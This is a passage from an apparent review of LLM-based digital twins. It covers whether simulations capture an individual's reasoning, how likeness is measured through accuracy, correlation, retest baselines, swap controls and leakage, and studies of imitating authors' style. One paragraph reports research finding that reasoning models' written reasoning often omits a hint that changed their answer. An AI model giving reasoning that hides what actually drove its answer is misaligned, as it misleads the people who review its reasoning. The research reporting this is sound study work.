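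This account is compatible with Andreas's, but it implies that the same simulated answers can have two explanations. Suppose Dr Matos advises waiting on seven days out of ten, and a simulation does so in 70% of runs. The simulation may have captured her variability, or each run may simulate one of the different doctors who could have written her columns, of whom 70% always advise waiting and the rest never do. A longer conversation could distinguish the two cases. In the second case, the first answer largely determines which kind of doctor the model simulates, so its advice on later, similar patients will agree with that answer, whereas Dr Matos's own advice would keep varying.

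### Reasons people give and reasons models write

To match a person's thought process, researchers need to know what it is, but the person's own account of it can be wrong. In one study from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using general ideas about what would be a sensible reason for it. A language model can easily supply such a reason too, so it might match a shopper's explanation word for word even though both explanations miss the cause.

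*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) defends verbal reports when people speak while doing the task, put into words only what is already in their attention, and don't try to explain or justify it. Reports made immediately after a short task can also be informative. If Dr Matos mutters "a hundred and forty, plus seventy" while working out a dose, that is good evidence of her method. If she is asked next week why she distrusts company-funded trials, her answer will be much weaker evidence of how she thinks. Columns and life-story interviews, the usual material for digital twins, consist largely of this weaker kind of evidence. Even thinking aloud cannot reveal an influence that never reaches attention, such as the position of the stockings.

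A model's written reasoning raises a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, reasoning that sounds exactly like Dr Matos is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer.

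### When personas change words but not behaviour

Models' descriptions of themselves can also fail to match their behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (June 2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues gave 11 models questionnaires about themselves and then observed them in four tasks. The tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, conformity to other people's opinions, how well stated confidence held up, and implicit bias. Some questions were about a specific task, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully. Others came from a Big Five questionnaire, whose scores predicted almost nothing about how the models behaved in the tasks.

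The task-specific answers did predict behaviour as long as the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation. When the researchers moved them into separate conversations, the link weakened or disappeared on three of the tasks. They then added personas, using 30 varied character descriptions:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
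| Conformity | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |

The figures are correlations between what a model reported about itself and what it did. For conformity, the early agreement evidently came from the questionnaire answers that were still in the prompt. Personas made the self-reports steadier across conversations in 75% of model and task combinations, but they did not restore the correlation with behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it. On implicit bias, the correlation was strongly negative throughout, so stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more biased responses.

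The personas were character descriptions, not records of real people, so the study cannot show how far a twin's behaviour departs from that of its original. Two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, also kept a positive link across conversations, though personas weakened it. People are inconsistent too. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.47 between human intentions and behaviour, and a faithful twin of Dr Matos should reproduce her own gap between what she says and what she does. But the results do undermine the common shortcut of checking that a persona fills in a personality questionnaire correctly and assuming that it will act accordingly.

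### Is prediction enough?

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper, *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, that simulations need a different design from "demographics in, behavior out". They propose that an AI interviewer ask people why they hold their views, and that software turn the answers into a graph of causes and effects, so that anyone can trace how a changed assumption leads to a new opinion. In their example, a participant believes that people worry less about privacy when they know how surveillance footage is used. When the software sets transparency to "high", the probability of privacy concern falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability of opposing surveillance falls from 0.7 to 0.2.

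These numbers illustrate a proposal and do not come from a test of its accuracy. The graph also relies on people's explanations of themselves, so it has the problem Nisbett and Wilson found. Li and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection, that people rationalise after the fact just as models do. They reply that human justifications, however imperfect, still draw on memory, values and beliefs about causes, while a model's do not. Andreas's evidence counts against the strongest form of that reply, since some models have internal states that track a writer's attitude and affect the text the models generate. Another objection is that real people contradict themselves. The position paper's answer is that a simulation may do so too, provided it can reproduce how a person arrives at the contradiction.

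The best argument against requiring a simulation to reason like the person it simulates is that many users need only correct predictions. *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) discusses reliabilism, the view that a good track record can justify using a simulation whose workings nobody understands. If a pollster's digital twins had correctly predicted the last hundred surveys, it would be odd to discard them because they reason differently from the people they simulate. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) likewise treats simulating personas and modelling cognitive processes as separate applications.

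Reliabilism is convincing for questions that resemble those in the track record. On other questions, a flawed procedure can fail without warning, as the ministry simulation did after twelve correct predictions out of twelve. A twin that merely predicts well is therefore suitable for a survey on a familiar topic. Using it to forecast how Dr Matos would react to an unprecedented policy is riskier, and a user who wants to know why she would object needs a twin that reasons as she does.

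### Four signs of deeper likeness

An observer who sees only behaviour can still look for signs that a simulation has more in common with a person than their answers. Three of the four signs below closely resemble criteria in the position paper, and the fourth comes from the textbook's evidence from errors.

**Transfer to new subjects.** If Dr Matos habitually asks who paid for a drug trial, a good simulation of her should produce the same question about a rail company's passenger forecast. If it does, it is probably not copying from her archive. It could still be reproducing a general type, since many doctors are suspicious of sponsors, so the prediction also has to distinguish her from her colleagues.

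A simulation should **respond to new information** as the person would, which includes keeping an opinion when the person would keep it. Dr Matos changes her mind when she hears that a new form saves five minutes per patient, but not when she hears that the minister has resigned. A model that changed its mind after every new piece of information would match her only in the first case.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of similar thinking than shared correct answers, because many methods can lead to a correct answer. Everyone who works out the child's dose properly gets 210 milligrams, but a simulation that gets 140 when Dr Matos does has probably left out the same step. Shared mistakes can still have different causes, though. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may name France as the champions. A person who missed the final might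 give the same answer.

Stated reasons alone are weak evidence of how a person or a model thinks, but an observer can test them by changing the facts they refer to. If Dr Matos opposes a drug because its maker paid for the trial, learning that a university paid for it should soften her opposition. If the simulation opposes the drug for the same reason, its opposition should soften by about as much.

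## How likeness to one person is measured

Most tests put the same questions to a person and to that person's digital twin, then compare the two sets of answers. A study can measure how close the twins' answers are to those of the people they represent, or how well the answers distinguish those people from one another, and twins can do well on either measure while doing badly on the other. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing which measure the study used and what it compared the score with.

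### Closeness and ranking

Accuracy measures how close the answers are. On a numerical scale, the usual formula is:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute difference / range)

An answer on a rating scale scores 1 − d/r, where d is the absolute difference between the twin's answer and the person's, and r is the distance between the ends of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, r is 6, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For yes-or-no questions, accuracy is the share of answers that match. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a data set of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions each, uses both measures.

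Correlation measures whether people with higher answers also have twins with higher answers. For one question, with people's answers x and their twins' answers y, it is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The result is 1 if the two sets of answers have an exact linear relation and rise together, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if the relation is exact but one falls as the other rises.

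Suppose three people answer 3, 4 and 5 on the seven-point scale, and three simulations try to predict them:

| Simulated answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 0.89 | none |
| 3, 5, 4 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 0.67 | 1 |

The first simulation gives the same answer for everyone, so it doesn't distinguish between them, yet no other simulation has higher accuracy. (Its correlation is undefined because its answers don't vary, but *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* counts such cases as 0.) The last simulation ranks everyone correctly, but each of its answers is two points too high. Picking numbers at random would give an average accuracy of 0.70, slightly higher than the last simulation's.

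In real data, too, correlation can improve with little or no gain in accuracy. For a question about feeling a lack of control in *Funhouse Mirrors*, replacing demographic prompts with each person's full survey record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins from a long-running German household survey and found that letting the models reason before answering improved correlation but not accuracy.

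The more important measure depends on the use. A company looking for its most likely customers needs the twins to rank people in the right order. A pollster who knows that the twins' answers are two points too high on average can subtract two. Someone who asks a single twin a single question needs an answer close to the one the person would give.

### Across people or across questions

A study can also calculate the correlation across many questions for one person. This correlation can be high even if the twin contains no information about that person. In the next invented example, three people rate their trust in four professions from 1 to 7, and every twin gives the average answer for each profession.

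| | Nurses | Teachers | Bankers | Advertisers | Correlation with twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inês | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.93 |
| Paulo | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Clara | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Every twin | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | |

The correlations are high because all three people trust nurses far more than advertisers, as most people would. But the three twins give identical answers on any single profession, so they cannot show that Inês trusts nurses more than Clara does. *Funhouse Mirrors* reports correlations across people. It notes that the original version of Park and colleagues' interview study reported much higher correlations across questions, which are not comparable with correlations across people.

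Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, deal with this by splitting each answer in two:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's deviation from it

Inês's 7 for nurses is an average of 6 plus a deviation of 1. Subtracting the averages from both the real and the simulated answers leaves only the individual deviations, which in this example are all zero for the twins. Few studies check whether simulations capture these deviations. Ahn and colleagues found 52 empirical papers that used simulated respondents, of which only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. None of the six reported how well the average answer would have predicted those answers.

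### Comparing twins with people's own consistency

People don't always give the same answer twice, so it would be unfair to expect a twin to match every answer. Researchers therefore put the same questions to the same people again, typically two to four weeks later, and measure test–retest agreement. Many then divide by it:

normalised accuracy = twin's accuracy / people's test–retest accuracy

A high normalised accuracy doesn't show that a twin captures much about the individual. Suppose people repeat 80% of their answers and their twins match 72%. The twins' normalised accuracy is 72/80, or 90%. If giving everybody the most common answer to each question matches 68%, that method has a normalised accuracy of 85%, even though it ignores the individual completely.

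A fairer figure is the share of the distance from the baseline to the retest:

share of the distance = (twin − baseline) / (retest − baseline)

In this example it is (72 − 68)/(80 − 68), or 33%. The twins achieve a third of the improvement that people's own earlier answers give over always predicting the most common answer.

The two figures can differ even more in practice. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed an evaluation of the Twin-2K-500 twins, the twins scored 72.7%, against 81.6% for the retest, so their normalised accuracy was 89%. Predicting the average answer of the other participants scored 75.6%, or 93% of the retest figure. The twins' share of the distance from this baseline to the retest was −48%. The baseline is demanding because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which the twins didn't have. A pollster hoping to skip the survey wouldn't have them either.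 Park and colleagues added a more realistic baseline, which used the most common answers from an older public survey.

Economists use a similar measure, called completeness. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) point out that 55% accuracy is impressive for predicting whether a share price will rise but terrible for predicting the movement of the Earth. They define a theory's completeness as its reduction in error from a naive baseline, divided by the largest reduction possible from the same inputs. Completeness differs from the share of the distance to the retest because its upper limit depends on those inputs. A twin built from age and sex alone might be 100% complete because it uses them perfectly, yet match the person's answers far less closely than the person does on a retest.

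Both figures depend on the baseline. If random guessing matches 50% of answers in the invented survey, using it as the baseline raises the twins' share from 33% to 73%. Li and colleagues, for example, set the zero point of their overall score at random guessing, which makes the score look better than it would if measured from the most common answer.

### Why a twin can beat the retest

Test–retest agreement is a useful benchmark but not a strict upper limit, because a person's earlier answer is partly a matter of chance. If Dr Matos advises waiting on seven days out of ten, and her decisions on different days are independent, two of them agree with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. A model that always predicts "wait" matches her 70% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 70% divided by 58%, or 121%.

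If a person advises waiting 70% of the time, a simulation that varies exactly as she does will match her only 58% of the time, while one that always advises waiting will match her 70% of the time. Accuracy therefore favours the less faithful model. One remedy is to have the model state a probability and grade it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if she advises waiting, 0 if not). Lower is better. Stating 70% every time scores 0.21, stating 50% scores 0.25 and stating 100% scores 0.30, so the probability that matches her behaviour gets the best score. Park and colleagues scored simulations of 200 participants in this way as an additional check.

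Correlations behave similarly. In classical test theory, as *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) explains, the correlation between a measured score and the true score behind it is the square root of the measure's reliability. After Ahn and colleagues removed the question averages from the Twin-2K-500 answers, the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.61. A predictor that knew everyone's stable opinions perfectly could therefore reach √0.61, or 0.78. Researchers can correct for noise on both sides with a formula named after the psychologist Charles Spearman:

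corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of people × reliability of simulation)

With an observed correlation of 0.47, a human reliability of 0.61 and a simulation that always repeats itself, the corrected figure is 0.60.

The length of the gap between the two surveys also affects the benchmark. People may remember their answers after a short gap and may have changed their minds after a long one. On 108 of 131 shared questions, Park and colleagues' participants were more consistent over two weeks than Americans in a much longer panel study. Sample size is also a problem, since Li and colleagues based their benchmark on only 13 people.

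Repeated answers can also show what kinds of individual differences there are to capture. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, 61% of the variance in people's deviations was stable over time. Only 6 of those 61 percentage points came from a general tendency to answer high or low, and the other 55 were specific to particular questions. A twin that learns that Paulo is generally trusting has therefore captured only a small part of what is stable in his answers, and would still have to learn his views on particular subjects, such as bankers.

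### Comparisons a sound test needs

A score means little without knowing how well the same test would have gone with less information, or with the wrong information. Five comparisons cover the main alternatives:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everyone | How easy are the questions? |
| No personal data | What does the model answer by default? |
| Demographics only | Would a group stereotype do as well? |
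| Another person's data | Does it matter whose data the model has? |
| Same person's data on another subject | Does the likeness extend beyond the subjects in the data? |

Even a model with no personal data can have a correlation above zero. In *Funhouse Mirrors* it was 0.08, because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the versions shifted the participants' and the model's answers in the same direction. Some of the twins' correlation may therefore not come from knowledge of the individuals.

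The last two comparisons are swap controls. The swap that takes the least computation reassigns the finished predictions to other people without changing the prompts. In one of Ahn and colleagues' data sets, the simulation explained 4.4% of the variance in people's deviations. After each of 10,000 random reassignments it explained no more than 0.04%, so the link to the individual was weak but real. Accuracy can fail to reveal such a link. Suppose three people answered 3, 4 and 5, and the predictions for them were 5, 6 and 7 respectively. Reassigning those predictions in any order leaves accuracy at 0.67 but can lower the correlation from 1 to −1.

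Swapping the input is more informative because it shows how the model uses the data. *Less Is Personal* (2026), which selects short user profiles for personalised models, uses several kinds of swap. The strictest replaces a record with one from another user that has similar content and is equally relevant to the question. Looser versions use a random user's record or another user's whole profile. For Dr Matos, the strictest version would replace her column on drug trials with a colleague's column on the same subject. If the predictions are just as good afterwards, the model was relying on the subject matter or on what doctors generally think. If they get worse, the model may have lost useful information, or the colleague's opinions may have misled it. Comparing this score with the score with no personal data helps to distinguish these two explanations.

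Data on another topic are harder to interpret. Dr Matos's column on a rail strike may contain nothing relevant to antibiotics, in which case even a perfect reader would do badly. A good test would predict her views on antibiotics from her rail column and, separately, from a colleague's rail column. If hers led to better predictions, that would be evidence of a habit that carries over between topics. Li and colleagues ran both kinds of swap, and accuracy fell sharply in each.

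### Leakage

A twin can also score well because the answer has leaked into its data. The simplest case is when the personal data and the test overlap. If an interviewer asks about religion and the test then asks how often the person attends services, the model only has to look up the answer. Park and colleagues screened all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions for near-duplicates and removed 27 survey questions.

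Training data are harder to check. Textbooks describe famous experiments along with their results, so a model can reproduce a result without predicting anybody's behaviour. The twins in *Funhouse Mirrors* showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. New questions are therefore a better test than well-known ones. For a published author, texts that came out after the model's training ended are also a better test.

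A third approach is fine-tuning. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 social science studies. It explained 7.6% of the variance in people's deviations in those studies but only 0.7% in 40 other studies. A comparable model without the fine-tuning explained 1.8% in those 40.

### Language models as judges

Accuracy and correlation only work for answers that can be turned into numbers. If the task is to write a letter as Dr Matos would, researchers often ask another language model whether the result resembles her real letters. This is quick and cheap, but researchers also need to test the judge, usually by comparing its ratings with people's ratings of the same texts.

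Simple agreement is misleading here for the same reason that accuracy is. Suppose a model and a human reader each call 80% of the simulated letters convincing, and they agree on 80% of the letters. If both had given their verdicts at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

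In this case it is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.38, which is much less reassuring than 80%.

Judges can also be biased. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time. A judge with this bias would favour the first of two letters, so a careful test shows each pair in both orders. A judge may also score a letter highly just because it sounds like a doctor. Asking the judge to pick Dr Matos's letter from several by her colleagues would be a better test of individuation.

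Human checks help, though they can be incomplete. Park and colleagues first used a language model to screen for duplicate questions, then had people check every pair it flagged. This catches false alarms but not duplicates the model missed. *Less Is Personal* has people compare outputs without knowing which method produced them.

### Whether a twin's scores mean what a person's do

Psychologists can use a digital twin's personality score like a person's, for instance to compare two people or link the trait to something else, only if the twin's answers relate to one another as human answers do. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested whether they do. In their main test, four models answered the Big Five Inventory in the role of participants from the Twin-2K-500 dataset. The prompts ranged from demographics alone to the participant's full record.

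Zhang and Ma treated the questionnaire as a network in which two items are linked if their answers are correlated after controlling for all the other items. They first checked whether the items form the same clusters in twins as in people, ideally one for each trait. They then checked whether each item is tied to its cluster as strongly in twins as in people. For example, "is talkative" might be only loosely related to the other extraversion items in people but almost interchangeable with them in twins. The item would then contribute differently to extraversion scores in the two groups, and a one-point gap between two twins might not mean the same as a one-point gap between two people.

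Gemma 4 reproduced the five clusters in every condition, and the other models did so in some. No model passed the second check in any condition. More than half of the items differed between the twins and the humans in how strongly they were tied to their cluster, and the ties were often stronger in the twins. But richer prompts made the trait scores more accurate and made their relationships with other psychological scales more like those of human scores. Information relevant to the Big Five worked nearly as well as the full record.

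A second data set covered 702 Americans during the Covid-19 pandemic and used a different questionnaire. The match was better, with differences in fewer than half of the items, but the human answers did not form five clean clusters there either, so the standard was less clear. Telling the models the date of the survey and what was happening in the pandemic barely changed their predictions, so the twins are doubtful evidence of how someone would have answered at a particular moment.

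Correlations across people for a single item were consistently lower than correlations across items for a single person. In a separate set of 17 tasks, mostly on judgment and decision-making, about half of the correlations across people were no better than chance. Zhang and Ma compared the higher, within-person correlations with random answers rather than with the average answer to each question, so much of that correlation may come from differences in the average answer between questions. When they adjusted the twins' answers to have the same distribution as people's, the correlations across people fell.

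Zhang and Ma conclude that researchers should treat twins' personality scores as a particular model's predictions, not as interchangeable with human measurements. A twin's extraversion score may be a reasonable guess at the person's, but a regression that uses such scores could partly reflect how the model fills in questionnaires.

### Whether twins can replace some human respondents

Digital twins could still save researchers money if they reduced the number of people to survey. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) defines statistical substitutability as how much twins' predictions can reduce the human data needed for a valid estimate of a particular quantity.

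Their approach relies on an existing method, prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. Suppose a researcher surveys 100 people and has twins of those 100 and of 10,000 others. The 10,000 twins give an average answer of 5.0. Among the 100 people, the twins' answers are on average 0.8 too high, so the corrected estimate is 4.2. The correction removes the twins' bias, however large, but the estimate is only more precise than the plain average of the 100 people if the twins also predict who is above and below average. With the best possible weighting of the predictions, the largest reduction in variance is:

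maximum reduction = ρ² / (1 + n/N)

Here ρ is the correlation across people, n is the number of people surveyed and N is the number of additional twins. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by about 25%, as if the researcher had surveyed 133 people instead of 100. A correlation of 0.2 reduces it by 4%, as if the researcher had surveyed about 104. For this purpose, the simulation that answered 5, 6 and 7 would be ideal and the one that always answered 4 would be worthless.

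In an experiment, differences between conditions can produce a high correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, even when the twins miss the differences between individuals. Suppose two people in one condition answer 2 and 3, two in another answer 6 and 7, and their twins answer 3, 2, 7 and 6. The overall correlation is 0.88, although the twins have the order backwards within each condition. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted each condition's average before calculating the correlation.

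They applied this to 12 experimental comparisons from Twin-2K-500, using existing predictions by GPT-4.1-mini. The median correlation within conditions was 0.03. In a test of framing, which presents the same choice as a gain or as a loss, the twins' average effect was close to the human one (0.94 standard deviations against 0.76), but the correlation was 0.003. The highest correlation, 0.26, came from a test of whether proportions sway people more than absolute numbers, where the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction.

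Wang and colleagues then asked whether twins could make up for a study recruiting only 90% of its intended participants. That requires a squared correlation above 0.10, or a correlation of at least 0.32. None of the 12 comparisons reached that level, and the twins did not make up the shortfall in any of 500 simulated repetitions of each study at its actual size.

Many of those tasks had little to do with the participants' profiles, so Wang and colleagues added a more favourable case, a study of how American Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, where party membership matters directly. Across six models, the best average correlation was 0.22, from GPT-5.4, and the largest reduction in variance was 6.9%. In all three model families, the newer version came closer to the human averages, but in one family its correlation was slightly lower than the older version's.

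These figures apply to particular questions and models, and twins could do much better on outcomes that their data help predict. With a correlation of 0.6, for example, they could in principle replace up to 36% of the respondents. A researcher would still have to survey some people on the same question to find out whether the correlation is that high.

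## Writing and talking like a particular person

Copying how a person writes might bring a model closer to how that person thinks. A novelist's next chapter or a friend's reply in a chat depends on what the writer notices, wants and expects, as well as on their style, so a model that could write the same thing might have captured more than the style.

### Continuing a novel

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models*, tested this idea on five new novels by well-known authors, including Stephen King's *Never Flinch* and Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*. All five came out after the tested models, so the novels were almost certainly not in their training data. Each model received roughly the first 5,000 words of a novel and wrote a continuation, which the researchers compared with the author's own.

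They started with eight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Seven were small, with one to seven billion weights, and the eighth was Google's much larger Gemini Pro 1.5. They dropped one of the small models because it often produced garbled text.

Every prompt told the model that it was the novel's author, but the other information about the author varied:

- Linguistic features came from software that analysed the opening chapters. It listed frequent words and word pairs, parts of speech, sentence lengths, recurring topics and emotional tone.
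- Concept mappings came from the same chapters. They are based on the theory, from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's *Metaphors We Live By*, that people understand abstract things through more concrete ones. People who think of time as money, for example, talk about spending, saving and wasting it. A program called MetaPro found metaphors in the text and reduced them to pairs such as "size is quality".
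- The author profile came from outside the book. It had three parts: a persona (such as age, nationality and writing habits), a background (education and major life events) and a Big Five personality profile.

Of the eleven conditions, one added nothing to the prompt, five each added a single element (linguistic features, concept mappings, persona, background or personality), and one added the whole profile. The other four combined the profile, linguistic features and concept mappings, with three using a pair and one using all three.

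Some of this material was not very specific to the individual author. The template for the personality prompt describes all traits as high, whoever the author is, and the example for King then defines the traits in general terms. If the other authors' prompts looked the same, a model could not learn from them how King differs from Collins. The paper credits the assessments to two psychologists in the main text but to ChatGPT in an appendix. The linguistic features contained more than style, since the list of frequent words for *Never Flinch* begins with "holly" and "izzy", the names of two characters.

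### Scoring the story

GPT-4 Turbo rated each continuation's style from 1 to 5, according to how likely it was that the same author had written both texts. To compare the stories, it also divided each text into events, recording the characters, location and main action of each. Software then compared the generated events with the real ones:

event score = 0.35 × characters + 0.15 × location + 0.50 × action

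The character value is the number of characters the two events share, divided by the number who appear in either. The location value is 1 for the same place, 0.5 for a place with a very similar name and 0 otherwise. The action value measures how similar in meaning the two descriptions of the action are.

Suppose that in the real chapter Holly and Izzy discuss a letter in an office, while in the generated one Holly reads a letter there alone. The two events share one of two characters, so the character value is 0.5. The location value is 1, and the action value might be 0.6. The event score is then 0.175 + 0.15 + 0.30, or 0.625. The software counts this pair as a match because it scores at least 0.5.

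It then calculates a score for the whole continuation:

structure score = 0.6 × average event score of the matches + 0.2 × coverage + 0.2 × order

Coverage is the number of matches divided by the number of events in whichever text has more. Order ranges from 0, if the matched events come in reverse order, to 1, if they come in the same order. It is also 0 if there are fewer than two matches. If each text has five events and the letter scene is the only match, the structure score is 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0, or 0.415.

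### The results and their weaknesses

Each model wrote ten continuations of each novel in each condition. From each set of ten, Zhang and colleagues kept the one with the highest BLEU score, which measures how many words and short phrases a text shares with the original. That left 385 continuations for automatic scoring. For each novel and condition, five literature students then rated the continuation with the best automatic score, without knowing which model wrote it. The table gives the results for seven of the eleven conditions.

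| Added to the prompt | Style, rated by people (1–5) | Structure, rated by people (1–5) | Overall, rated by people (1–5) | Automatic structure score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept mappings and linguistic features | 3.40 | 2.60 | 2.90 | 0.167 |
| Persona | 2.90 | 1.80 | 2.40 | 0.112 |
| Concept mappings | 2.80 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 0.103 |
| Linguistic features | 2.60 | 1.80 | 2.20 | 0.113 |
| Profile | 2.40 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 0.107 |
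| Nothing | 2.40 | 1.40 | 1.70 | 0.098 |
| Profile, concept mappings and linguistic features | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 0.122 |

The combination of concept mappings and linguistic features did best on all four measures. The students gave their lowest overall rating to the prompt that contained everything, although it had the third-highest automatic structure score of the eleven. Zhang and colleagues concluded that concept mappings and linguistic features complement each other, whereas biographical information adds noise. They also concluded that models copy style better than narrative structure, and saw this as a limit on how deeply models can simulate an author's thinking.

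The first conclusion rests on only five books. Among single features, a persona of a few lines tied with concept mappings in the students' overall ratings, so the evidence that biography is less useful is mixed. GPT-4 Turbo's average style ratings differed little between conditions, ranging from 2.51 to 3.09, while ratings within a single condition typically varied by about 1.5 points. GPT-4 Turbo gave the profile its highest style rating, but the students rated the profile no higher for style than the prompt with nothing added.

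Another problem is how the texts were selected. The students saw the best of 70 attempts, ten from each of seven models, and both rounds of selection used the real chapter, which nobody would have when simulating an author in practice. The first round, which used BLEU scores, may also have been close to arbitrary. The scores averaged about 0.001 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, and Gemini Pro 1.5 had the lowest average of the seven remaining models but the highest rating for style.

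Even in the condition with the best average structure score, 0.167, most continuations probably got no events right, rather than each getting about a sixth of the story right. A match requires an event score of at least 0.5, so a continuation with any match has a structure score of at least 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30, and one with no match scores 0. The average of 0.167 therefore allows at most 56% of the continuations to have a match, which would require each of them to score exactly 0.30. But the scores had a standard deviation of 0.257, so some must have been much higher, which lowers the maximum to about 42%. This means that at least 21 of the 35 continuations had no event in common with the real chapter, as this measure defines it.

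Zhang and colleagues also argue that larger models will not solve the problem. Among Alibaba's three models, the style rating rose with size from 2.18 to 3.42, while the structure score fell from 0.117 to 0.068. But the largest had only seven billion weights, and the structure scores varied so much from text to text that the fall could be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the far larger models of late 2026.

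### What a wrong guess about the plot shows

The opening of *Never Flinch* breaks off as two detectives, Izzy and Tom, go to find a sick man who says he framed a colleague. The model with nothing added to its prompt wrote their meeting with him, as most readers would expect. King instead switches to Holly, who puts off filling in an insurance form and emails Izzy about an anonymous letter. The model's guess was reasonable, but it would get little or no credit for structure.

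The version with concept mappings and linguistic features also switches to Holly, which Zhang and colleagues count in its favour. But her Prius turns into a Ford pickup, and she has a long, barely coherent conversation with a man who cleans cars. The model may have written about her only because her name was first in the list of frequent words.

A model's failure to guess a plot is weak evidence that it can't reproduce how the author thinks. A novelist chooses the next scene partly to set up events hundreds of pages later, and the first 5,000 words may contain no sign of those events. If King had to rewrite the chapter from scratch, he might not match his original either. The experiment has no equivalent of test–retest agreement, so nobody knows what structure score King, his editor or a devoted reader would get.

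Even so, a good simulation of King should have some advantage. If he often cuts away from a scene just before a confrontation, a model that had learned this habit would be more likely to leave the detectives in the corridor. A swap control could test for this kind of knowledge by checking whether continuations of *Never Flinch* written with King's features resemble the real chapter more than continuations written with Collins's features. The eleven conditions don't include this comparison.

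### Imitating style when the content is given

Another approach is to give the imitator the events of a passage and judge only how it narrates them. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each author, they received 20 excerpts, a description of the author's voice and a detailed account of what happens in a real passage by that author. Readers then compared the two versions with the original and chose the one that better captured the author's style.

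When the models were only prompted, expert readers chose the AI's version about 29% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the test passages. After fine-tuning, expert readers chose the AI's version 74% of the time and general readers 80%. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. How much an author had written made almost no difference to the results.

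This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can capture a published author's style. But the AI competed with other people's imitations, not with new work by the author. The author had also decided beforehand what would happen in the passage, so neither the models nor the human writers had to make a choice like King's between staying with the detectives and switching to Holly. Some writers similarly distinguish a text from the thinking behind it. According to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), many writers who discovered that they had preferred AI prose began to see the value of writing in its process and intention.

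*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 400 everyday writers of news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and had to recreate that text. The table shows how often classifiers trained on human writing attributed the imitation and the original to the same person, as a range across models.

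| Type of text | With five samples | With only the summary |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The right-hand column shows that the summary alone accounted for most of the apparent success with news articles, perhaps because the classifiers were partly recognising the subject or the genre. The samples helped more with emails and blogs, but the blog imitations still failed about four times out of five.

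Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. Choosing samples on the same subject as the target text, much as retrieval software does, made the imitations worse. In a test on emails, a second type of classifier placed the right person among its top five candidates 69% of the time when the samples were random, but only 36% when they were on the same subject. Wang and colleagues suggest that texts on a single subject show less of a person's stylistic range. If Dr Matos's digital twin retrieves only her notes on coughs, it may find the relevant facts but imitate her writing less well.

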